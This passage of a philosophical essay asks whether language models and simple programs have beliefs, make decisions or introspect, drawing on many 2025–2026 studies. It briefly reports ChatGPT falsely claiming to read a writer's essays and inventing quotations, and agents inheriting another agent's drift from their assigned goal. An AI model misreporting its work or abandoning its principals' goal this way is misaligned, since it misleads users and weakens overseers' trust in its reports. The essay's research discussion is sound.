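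They conclude that it can be legitimate to ascribe beliefs to language models in an undemanding sense, where a belief is an inner state that has content and plays the usual causal role of a belief. They base this partly on how readily people talk about models in mental terms, though they accept that further facts can overturn this evidence, as happened with ELIZA. The evidence is weak because people say similar things about cars and thermostats, so the conclusion has to rest mostly on the argument about inner states.

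### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" means here. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that her concept of the animal, and not her concept of the cricket bat, led her to speak.

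They argue that a language model has nothing comparable. It turns text into numbered chunks, called tokens, and then into lists of numbers, called vectors. The word "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, so they conclude that nothing inside the model could determine which meaning is intended.

That is true only of the first stage. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, every layer of the network updates each word's vector using the words before it. By the later layers, "bat" after a sentence about caves can have a very different vector from "bat" after a sentence about cricket. These vectors may not amount to two concepts, but the first-stage vector can't show that they don't.

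In their second argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistics as English texts. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, so they conclude that its parameters can't contain the meanings. This shows at most that a model's inner states don't fix the meanings by themselves. Many philosophers hold that the same is true of people, because what our words refer to also depends on our history and surroundings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this about reference, but insist that a speaker must at least intend to use a word as others do.

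They explain why a model's replies seem meaningful by comparing them to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. The ant hasn't said anything, but a passer-by will still read the sentence. Similarly, readers of a chatbot's replies pretend that a competent speaker wrote them, and often learn something true by doing so.

Stone and Stojnić disagree about meaning. They argue that the social conventions of English are enough to make "Madrid is the capital of Spain" a true sentence when Claude produces it, whether or not Claude has a mind or any intentions. We need ordinary meanings even to describe a model's errors, because a statement can be false only if it means something. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose some of her essays to send to a literary agent. It falsely told her that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines,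 supposedly from the essays, that she had never written.

Their view is the more plausible of the two, but it doesn't support the claim that models think, because it makes meaning independent of the producer's mind. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French has a mind, whether or not we count the sentences as meaningful. Meaningful output would not be enough to meet Davidson's condition, because he required a speaker who also interprets others.

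### What each side would count as evidence

These authors disagree about which evidence matters as well as what it shows, so a result that would persuade one may be irrelevant to another.

| Authors | What would bear most on their view |
|---|---|
| Stoljar and Zhang | Whether a model's conclusions about the world usually follow from beliefs about the world and not only about words |
| Gottlieb and colleagues | Whether a reason can change a model's steps by becoming something the model believes |
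| Goldstein and Levinstein | Whether a model's behaviour is stable enough for goals to be its best explanation |
| Cappelen and Dever | What people can observe a model doing, such as understanding and answering questions |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Whether a model has separate states for separate meanings, and whether they explain what it writes |
| Grzankowski and colleagues | Whether a non-mental explanation really competes with the mental one and predicts more |

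One experiment could bear on several rows at once. Researchers could find the inner states that a model uses for the animal called a bat and for a cricket bat, then swap one for the other while the model answers a question such as "could the bat in the window get out by itself?". If the answer changed from "yes, if you open the window" to "no, someone will have to pull it out" while the question's text stayed the same, the two states would differ in meaning and the model would be using that difference to reach a conclusion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to explain why such states are not concepts, and Stoljar and Zhang why the conclusion is only about words. Gottlieb and colleagues could still say that each state merely triggers its usual associations, so the question would have to be one that the model could answer only by combining several facts about the object.

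## When a branch in a program counts as a decision

A branch is a point where a program does one thing if a condition holds and something else if it doesn't. The self-editing thermostat program reaches one every minute, when it switches the heater on or off, and another every night, when the line `if shortfall > 0` determines whether it edits its own file. Programmers would say that the program "decides" to do these things, and in that sense every program with an if-statement makes decisions.

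The word means more when we use it of a person. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that forming an intention ends a person's deliberation about what to do and starts them reasoning about how to do it. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) argues that research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, challenges both claims. Either way, a person who decides has usually weighed one course of action against another, which the thermostat program does not do. The main candidates for what the program lacks are separate beliefs and desires, sensitivity to the effects of its actions, planning, and learning from reward.

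### Separate beliefs and desires

Carruthers requires that a belief and a desire jointly produce the act because of how their parts fit together. In his example of the new plants and the rain, the belief and the desire combine because both are about water. A wish to read a book, which you may have at the same time, plays no part. He gives a general rule of this kind for a foraging honeybee: for any F and G, if the bee is at G, wants F, and F lies m metres from G in a certain direction, it flies m metres in that direction.

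The thermostat program's nightly branch comes closer to this than the branch it runs every minute. The log holds information, `GOAL` holds an aim, and together they determine the edit. But each day's average is a number without parts, and the program can use it only for one subtraction.

A program with the right structure would be easy to write. A delivery robot could store a table of where things are and a list of what to fetch, and apply Carruthers's rule in a few lines of code. But Carruthers also requires such states to have content. As with the program that inferred slippery paths, we would first need a theory of representation to tell whether they do.

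### Whether the effects of an action matter

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) avoid this difficulty in *Discovering Agents* by defining an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If an experimenter swaps the two probabilities for the cheese, trying to go right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will start trying to go left.

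Kenton and colleagues apply the test to an ordinary thermostat by imagining a heater that cools the room. The thermostat would still behave the same way, so it fails. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its design process together pass.

The self-editing thermostat program is a harder case because it does change its own rule. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that "on" cools the room. On a cold morning the reading is 18.6, so the program switches the heater on. The room gets colder, and the heater stays on all day. If the day's average is 15.0, the program raises its threshold from 19.0 to 23.0 that night and to 27.0 the next, but it never leaves the heater off.

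The program fails a check in Kenton and colleagues' formal definition, though it might seem to have adapted because the threshold would have moved only to 19.4 with a working heater. In this check, the experimenter cuts the action off from all its effects and sees whether the system's rule still changes. An agent whose actions achieve nothing has no reason to switch from one rule to another. But with the heater disconnected, the thermostat program still raises its threshold by 4.0 after a day that averages 15.0, and by 1.0 after a day that averages 18.0, because it responds to the temperature and not to what the heater does.

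A small addition near the top of the file would let it pass:

```python
def change(command):
    before = read_temperature()
    set_heater(command)
    time.sleep(600)
    return read_temperature() - before

effect = change(True) - change(False)
```

The heater line then becomes `set_heater(effect * (THRESHOLD - t) > 0)`, and the nightly condition becomes `if shortfall > 0 and effect > 0`. Each time it starts, the new version runs the heater for ten minutes, leaves it off for ten, and compares the temperature changes. With a working heater, the room might warm by 0.5 °C and then cool by 0.3, so the effect is 0.8 and the program behaves as it did before. With the rewired heater, the room might cool by 0.9 and then by 0.3, so the effect is −0.6 and the program switches the device on only when the room is too warm. If someone disconnects the heater, the effect is zero (given an exact sensor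 and a steady drift in temperature), so the heater stays off and the threshold stays the same in any weather.

Unlike the original, this version switches the heater on or leaves it off depending on what switching it on achieves. That is part of what we mean when we say that someone turned the heating on to get warm. But it has only two options and one number to choose by, so "decides" is still generous. The causal test seems to identify something that is necessary for a decision but not sufficient.

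The test also has practical limits, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Someone has to label by hand which variables are rules and which are events, and the answer is only ever yes or no. The paper's own measure gives a degree, based on how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. But like the agent-or-device calculation, this measures prediction, so an ordinary thermostat that always switches correctly gets the maximum too. It would keep that score after the rewiring, because reliably bad results score the same as reliably good ones unless the researcher adds a minus sign.

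### Planning and learning from reward

The new version of the program measures what its heater does, but it never predicts two futures and compares them. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agency. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* draws a related distinction between goal-directed and habitual control. In goal-directed control, a system separately represents how good each outcome is and which actions lead to it, and uses both to work out the best action. In habitual control, it has learned only which actions tend to turn out well in which situations.

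Psychologists can test whether an animal is acting from habit by making the outcome of its action less valuable. For example, they let a rat that has learned to press a lever for food eat its fill before the next test. If the rat presses less straight away, it must be taking the food's value into account. A rat acting from habit will keep pressing for a while.

Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, produces habits in this sense. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After acting, it adjusts the estimate by a fraction of the error

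R + γQ′ − Q,

where R is the reward it has just received, Q′ is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a heating controller gets a reward of 10 if the room is warm at 7:00, which requires heating from 6:00. All its estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each adjustment halves the error. On the first morning that it happens to heat from 6:00 to 7:00, its estimate for heating at 6:30 rises to 5. On the second such morning, its estimate for heating at 6:00 rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25, although heating at 6:00 earns no reward by itself.

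Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this sort of learning is what makes a system an agent. He starts from Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to respond to what its inner states indicate, like the rat that follows white walls. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that learned to label pictures, meets this condition but pursues no goal, because its labels have no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner learns to do one thing because it makes a later reward possible. Neither version of the thermostat program learns this way.

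Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whether a system that has stopped learning can be an agent. Engineers often train a system and then freeze it. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen system, which would no longer adapt. Butlin says the frozen system is still an agent because the right kind of learning produced its behaviour. He accepts that on his view a perfect replica of an adult human that arose by chance would not be an agent at first.

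That may be acceptable for agency, if having a goal depends on having a history, but it is harder to accept for decisions. If the replica weighs up two jobs exactly as the original person does, it is odd to say that only one of them is deciding. Butlin looks to history because AlexNet and a simple reinforcement learner both do very little reasoning at the moment they respond. But perhaps neither decides anything at that moment, even if one of them is an agent.

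Forward planning is closer to what people mean by deciding. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that search ahead through a model of their environment may reasonably count as acting for reasons. Dung thinks such planning shows only goal-directed control. He suggests that a system could act on reasons of its own if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons, and leaves open whether a simpler system could do so too.

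### A chess engine, a game player and a language model

The standards give different verdicts on real systems.

| System | Separate, structured beliefs and desires | Adapts if its actions have different effects | Compares predicted outcomes | Learned from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-editing thermostat program | No | No | No | No |
| Version that tests its heater | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chess engine with hand-written rules | Yes, if its states have content | Only if someone updates its rules | Yes | No |
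| Q-learning game player, frozen after training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Language model in a scaffold | Disputed | Yes, if the effects appear in its text | Sometimes, often inaccurately | Often, in part |

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best result. It may leave an undefended queen alone because taking it would allow checkmate. Its record of the position is separate from its scoring. If the players agreed to change how knights move, the engine would play as before until a programmer edited its rules, and then it would adapt at once. The causal test doesn't settle whether that edit gives the engine new information or makes it a different engine. According to Butlin, planning with a model supplied by a programmer isn't agency, because it involves no learning. This standard seems too strict for decisions,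 because the engine still works out for itself which move to make.

Learning from reward isn't enough to meet Carruthers's condition. Butlin describes a Q-learning system that reached human-level scores on Atari video games. Its estimate for an action is a single number that combines what the action leads to with how good that is, so it has no separate belief and desire. A reinforcement learner that stores outcomes and their values in separate tables and searches ahead comes much closer to meeting the condition.

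Language models are the hardest to classify. Butlin (2022) argued that models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. This argument now applies to fewer systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffolds that use reinforcement learning to adapt an agent's behaviour to feedback on its actions.

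Some evidence suggests that such agents have inner models of their surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes written as text. They trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's inner states. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and, on average, placed the model's position and the goal within two squares of their true locations. About 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real maze were right for the reconstructed one, so many of the model's mistakes look like sensible moves based on an inaccurate map.

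The model's plans were short. After it had reasoned, a second probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but no probe predicted the next five moves correctly more than about 7% of the time. The model also went for objects that usually matter in games, picking up a useless key 17% of the time in mazes with no door. Simple edits to its internal states didn't reliably change its moves, so Arghal and colleagues haven't established that the map guides those moves.

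Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested whether language models choose better after predicting the results of their actions. Three models made 1,590 choices in a simulated household, each with four possible actions. When the researchers told the models what each action would really do, the models chose the best one 8 to 11 percentage points more often. The models' own predictions changed the figure by at most 1.2 points. When the researchers reversed the results, so that actions that worked seemed to fail and actions that failed seemed to work, accuracy fell by 7.5 to 9.8 points. So the models respond to information about the effects of their actions, as the causal test requires, but they are poor at supplying it themselves.

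Predicting did help over whole tasks, raising one model's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, although two thirds of the objects it was looking for were not where it predicted. Notes that only repeated what the model had already seen produced two thirds of that gain, which suggests that predicting helped mainly by reminding the model of what it knew. The models were fairly small and looked only one step ahead, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well predict better.

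A planner also needs a goal that lasts. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested tended to drift from its assigned goal over long tasks. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. The agents managed a simulated share portfolio for profit while messages pressed them to put the environment first. All but the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps. But when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all versions of this test. Agents that abandon a clearly stated goal because of another agent's earlier moves seem to be continuing a pattern at least as much as pursuing the goal.

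Research on the models' own preferences is mixed. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and their preferences were similar. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that the order in which a model ranks its options is relatively stable, but the strength of its preferences is not. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found significant incoherence even in the most capable models, though less when the models had time to reason. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), every model struggled to describe the goal that best explained its own choices. The models' preferences are stable enough to predict many choices, but not stable enough to count as a settled set of desires.

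An agent built on a language model can therefore make decisions in a fairly full sense when it compares the likely results of several actions and picks one on that basis. That doesn't make everything it does a decision, just as not everything a person does is one.

### Whether a programmed choice is a choice

If a program can't choose anything because its code and inputs determine what it does, then people can't choose either, provided physical laws determine what happens in their brains. Adding randomness wouldn't make a program's behavior a choice. If a thermostat program tossed a coin every minute, we would have even less reason to say that it decides. Dung makes a similar point about a robot that picks all its movements at random.

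The causal test shows how a determined system can still have alternatives in one sense. The version of the program that tests its heater will always do the same thing given the same readings, but it would have done something else if the heater had worked differently. Many philosophers think choice requires only this conditional kind of "could have done otherwise".

A better version of the objection is that the choice belongs to the programmer. This is true of the original thermostat program, whose programmer decided in advance what it would do at every temperature. The objection is much less convincing for a chess engine. Its programmers wrote the method for finding moves, but they didn't choose the thirtieth move of a game they had never seen, and they might have chosen a worse one themselves.

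Dung thinks a system is more autonomous the more it relies on what it has learned and the less on what its designer built in. Dennett asked why the link between a situation and a response must come from learning, when evolution or design could produce the same link. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, plants and thermostats would count as agents, but admits this is not a satisfying answer. Requiring planning is a better answer, since it excludes plants and thermostats whatever their origins.

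A history of training can't rule out choice either, because most psychologists and neuroscientists who study agency think that people are reinforcement learners too, as Butlin notes. Sripada asks in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* whether a reinforcement learner could deserve praise, blame or punishment. That is a separate question, since a three-year-old can choose between two biscuits long before anyone would hold the child morally responsible for the choice.

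## Reading one's own code and knowing one's own mind

People can usually say something about what they were thinking when they made a decision. They know this by introspection, which means learning about one's own current mental states from the inside and not by observing one's own behaviour. The self-editing thermostat program may seem to do something similar when it reads its threshold from its own source file, but self-reference alone is weak evidence of a mind. Logicians have known since the 1930s that a program can refer to itself without any special equipment.

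### Programs that contain their own text

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without opening the file that holds it. Two lines of Python are enough:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is the same two lines. (Python turns the doubled percent sign into a single one as it fills the gap.)

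A small change gives a program that prints a true fact about itself:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

It prints 50, which is the number of characters in its source code, counting the line break.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the same trick works for anything a program can compute. For any computable task g that takes a program's text p and another input y, his recursion theorem, which has a short proof, guarantees that some program performs g on its own text and y.

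1. For any program x with two inputs, let d(x) be the text of a program that runs x with x's own text as the first input. Producing d(x) from x is simple text editing.
2. Let h be a program that takes x and y and computes g(d(x), y).
3. Let e be d(h). Running e on y then means running h on the text of h and y.
4. The result is g(d(h), y), which is g(e, y). So e performs g on its own text.

In the program that prints 50, g counts the characters in p and ignores y. The theorem holds for every general-purpose programming language, so a word processor, a video game or the thermostat program could contain a complete description of itself. A standard for thinking that required only such a description would be far too easy to meet.

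### Source text, running state and what the state represents

A program's source code doesn't record what the program is doing at a given moment. Halfway through the day, the thermostat program's file still contains the line `log = []`, although the log in memory holds 720 readings. If someone then changed the threshold in the file, the program would keep using the old one until it restarted, because Python read the file only at the start.

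3-Lisp, a programming language that Brian Cantwell Smith designed in the early 1980s, gives a program access to its running state as well. A Lisp program normally runs inside an interpreter, another program that carries out its instructions. In 3-Lisp, a program can run some of its own code at the interpreter's level. That code receives, as ordinary data, the expression the interpreter was working on, a list of what each name currently stands for, and a description of what remains to be done with the result. It can change any of these before the program continues, and the changes affect what the program does next, because Smith required a causal connection between the description of the program's state and the state itself. The inspecting code also has an interpreter, which the program can inspect in the same way, and in principle there is no limit to the number of levels.

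A thermostat program written in 3-Lisp could read that `t` currently has the value 18.6 and that the next step compares it with the threshold. It could also change the number before the comparison. But it would have no access to what the number represents, the temperature of a particular room. If a programmer added the comment "room temperature in °C", the program could read that too, but only as more characters.

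The same distinctions apply to a language model. A model running in a scaffold can open the scaffold's code, much as the thermostat program opens its file. It could also open the file that stores its parameters, but it would learn very little from hundreds of billions of numbers. Its running state consists of its activations. The network keeps intermediate results from earlier words and uses them when it processes later ones, so it always draws on its own earlier states.

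However, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that using a state is different from representing it. They compare an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, with a reflective one, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. 3-Lisp was built for reflective programs. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models have learned to do anything like this.

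### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says that a model shows introspective awareness if it can describe some aspect of its internal state in a way that meets four criteria.

1. **Accuracy.** The description is true.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
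3. **Internality.** The influence runs inside the model and not through text that it has already written. A model that keeps returning to one topic, and infers from its own sentences that it is obsessed with it, does not meet this criterion.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers a fact about its state, such as that it is having a thought about love, and the description comes from that. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a network so that it is likely to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The answer "I am thinking about love" might result only from the pressure towards that word.

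The program that prints 50 meets only the accuracy criterion. If someone added a comment to its file, it would still print 50, which would be wrong.

The thermostat program does better when it reads its file. What it reads is normally accurate, and it is grounded, because the threshold in memory came from that line in the file. But what it reads is connected to the threshold through a file, which the program itself may have written the night before. Any other program on the computer can read that file equally well. A person looking at a scan of their own brain is in a similar position, since the scan is accurate and their brain caused it, but their doctor could learn just as much from it.

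Another line of the program comes closer to introspection. To find the text it has to replace, the program builds the string `THRESHOLD = 19.0` from the number in its memory. The string is accurate, would be different if the number were different, and doesn't come from the file, so the line meets three of the four criteria. It fails the fourth, metacognitive representation, because it only turns a number into text. That criterion is therefore the main one separating introspection from routine programming, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments support it only indirectly.

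### Planting a concept in a language model

Conversation alone can't show whether a model introspects, because the model may be imitating the human reports in its training data. Lindsey therefore plants a known state in the model and checks whether the model's report matches it. In this method, called concept injection, the researcher records the model's activations in response to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. The researcher then adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, after telling the model that thoughts may be injected and asking whether it detects one and what it is about.

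Lindsey tried this with 50 randomly chosen words on several Claude models. A trial counted as successful only if the model answered coherently, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the word. The order of the report and the word matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most effective strength and injected the concept about two thirds of the way through the network. They never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

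The model's answer to the yes-or-no part of the question is the indirect evidence for metacognitive representation. An injected "bread" state makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection to the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought". Lindsey also checked whether injections simply make Opus 4.1 more agreeable, and found that they did not increase how often it answered yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

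Most trials failed. In one, the injected concept was "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had plainly affected the answer, but the model hadn't detected it. Strong injections often produced nonsense. Even in successful trials, the model added details that nobody could check, such as a claim that the thought felt intrusive.

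A further experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier states without being told to introspect. The researcher asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. If the researcher had injected "bread" into its activations while it read the sentence, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Injecting a different word did not have the same effect. The model's judgement about what it had intended therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the visible text.

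### Signals that don't reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with a stricter design. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance, and stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The model therefore had to rely on stored results from the earlier part. They measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" instead of collecting replies.

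With a plain description of the experiment, the probability of a yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

The results from the other prompts don't support the idea that the model needed to learn how introspection works. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy (the average of the success rates with and without an injection) was highest, at 84%, when the added document was meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The choice of prompt clearly has a large effect on accuracy, but nobody yet knows why.

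Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, numbering the concepts in a new order each time. Perfect answers would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With the best prompt, the signal in a late layer carried 1.66 bits. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Signs of a yes answer were strong in the late middle layers but faded in the last few, so the model's final answer left out information present in earlier layers.

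*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how such a signal affects the answer in another open model, Gemma 3 27B. Normally, certain learned features in the later layers, called gates, push the model towards answering no. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each of which responds to a particular kind of disturbance. Together these features suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes. When the researchers restored the gates' normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended largely on different parts of the network.

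The ability to detect injections came from later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. OLMo 3.1 32B, another developer's open model with all its training stages publicly available, gained the ability only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0 to 7.3%. Low detection rates may therefore partly reflect a trained reluctance to claim inner states.

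### Noticing a disturbance and knowing a thought

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect an anomaly without identifying its content. They injected 821 concepts into two much larger open models. At the most effective layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". A content-sensitive mechanism should have produced mistakes related to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

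Some of the yes answers also reflected a general tendency to say yes. At one of the settings where detection looked most genuine, the injected Qwen model reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It said yes more often to the real detection question, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it detects something. The problem can be worse in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections pushed them towards yes even on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

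To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed able to detect injections, often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. They conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is irregular.

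This result undermines the claim that models can tell when someone has tampered with their activations, but it doesn't show that they fail to introspect. A person can know that they are anxious without knowing whether coffee or bad news is the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from.

Their deeper objection is that even perfect detection would not be enough. Suppose a programmer adds a line to the thermostat program that prints "something has interfered with my reading" whenever the temperature jumps by more than five degrees in a minute. If someone holds a lighter to the sensor, the message is accurate, depends on a number in the program's memory, doesn't come from earlier output, and isn't a direct translation of the number into words. The line would pass the same kind of indirect test as Claude did, but it only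 connects a temperature jump to a sentence, without representing anything as a state of the program.

Singh and colleagues suggest three criteria for better evidence that a state represents "my processing is abnormal." The state should respond to many relevant kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the system should use it, for example to make an answer more cautious. Researchers should also be able to separate it from whatever cue usually triggers it. The thermostat program's warning fails at least the second criterion, because the program goes on using the reading exactly as before.

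Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that avoids the bias towards yes. A prompt contains ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Three fairly small models identified the right word between 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. These rates are not typical, because the researchers had selected concepts that worked well in earlier trials, and Llama often reported an injection when there was none. But the text was the same in every version of a trial, so the models must have used information from inside the network. When the researchers took the parts of the network that select a position and redirected them towards another word, the models usually reported that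 word.

Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation. That is reasonable for a modest sense of "introspection". Their argument doesn't resolve the objection about representation, because a car's dashboard can also show which door is open, using a wire from each door.

People may also find the stronger standard hard to meet. In a classic 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people often gave confident but invented explanations of their own behaviour, and Lederman and Mahowald compare their models to these people. Perhaps people too can notice that something unusual is happening in their minds and then guess what it is. If so, a definition that excludes this process would exclude much of what we ordinarily call introspection.

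Other experiments test whether models know their own tendencies, a kind of knowledge Lindsey prefers to call self-modelling. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy. The model saw examples of choices based on randomly chosen weights for five features, but it never saw the weights. Its later reports of how much it valued each feature correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, compared with 0.10 for a model without this training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) likewise found that frontier models have information about their own ways of responding that other models lack. These results show self-knowledge, but the models could be recalling a stored fact, such as "I care a lot about ceiling height", rather than observing a current state.

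### Whether thinking requires self-inspection

Human infants and most animals probably cannot describe or reflect on their own thoughts, but many of them plausibly think. Some animals do seem to monitor their own uncertainty. Rhesus monkeys appear to know when they remember something, and bees sometimes decline a hard choice. Carruthers and others have replied that such behaviour may require only ordinary mental states about the world, rather than states about the animal's own mind. If thinking required the ability to inspect one's own thoughts, whether monkeys think at all would depend on this technical dispute, which is hard to believe.

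If a state counted as a thought only when its owner had another thought about it, the second thought would require a third, and so on forever. Anyone who says that thinking requires self-inspection also needs a way to stop this regress.

The computer scientist Donald Perlis argues in *Consciousness as Self-Function* (1997) that self-reference is basic to thought, although his main subject is consciousness. He starts with an example of a mistake. You see that John has grey hair and believe that he is old, then learn that he is 25. To correct the mistake, you have to treat "John is old" as something you believed rather than as a fact. A person who could never separate appearance from reality would be puzzled when things blurred in the rain or disappeared at nightfall. Perlis thinks that losing this distinction completely would be "the loss of thought altogether".

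Perlis agrees that ordinary self-description is not enough. A sentence such as "this sentence has five words" refers to itself only because a reader interprets it that way. A robot named Ralph might store the sentences "I am Ralph" and "Ralph has a broken arm" and use them to order a new arm, but it could do the same for another robot. Perlis calls these cases weak self-reference. A quine seems to belong with them.

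Perlis thinks a robot needs strong self-reference when it has a deadline. If Ralph needs the arm within 24 hours, he must not spend too long planning how to get it. He could monitor his planning time, but monitoring also takes time, so he would have to monitor that too. Perlis argues that Ralph can avoid an endless series of monitors only by treating the planning and the monitoring as one process. By his definition, a system has strong self-reference if it models an activity of its own, the modelling is part of that activity, and the model includes that fact. His example is a person who says "I am now speaking English". Perlis calls these conditions rough guides and says that, as far as he knows, nobody had built a machine that met them.

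The deadline argument is weaker than it looks, because a program can meet a deadline by checking a clock, without any self-model. A chess engine with ten seconds to move can check the time every few thousand positions and stop when the ten seconds are over. Each check takes time, but the clock includes that time, so the engine doesn't need a second monitor.

Correcting mistakes doesn't always require self-reference either. If the thermostat program had two sensors, it could ignore one that had stayed at exactly 18.6 for a day while the other went up and down, and so correct an error without representing any of its states as a belief. Perlis can fairly reply that this handles only one kind of error, which the programmer had foreseen. A system that could treat any of its own views as possibly wrong would be far more flexible. That makes self-reference valuable for thinking, but it doesn't show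 that thinking requires it.

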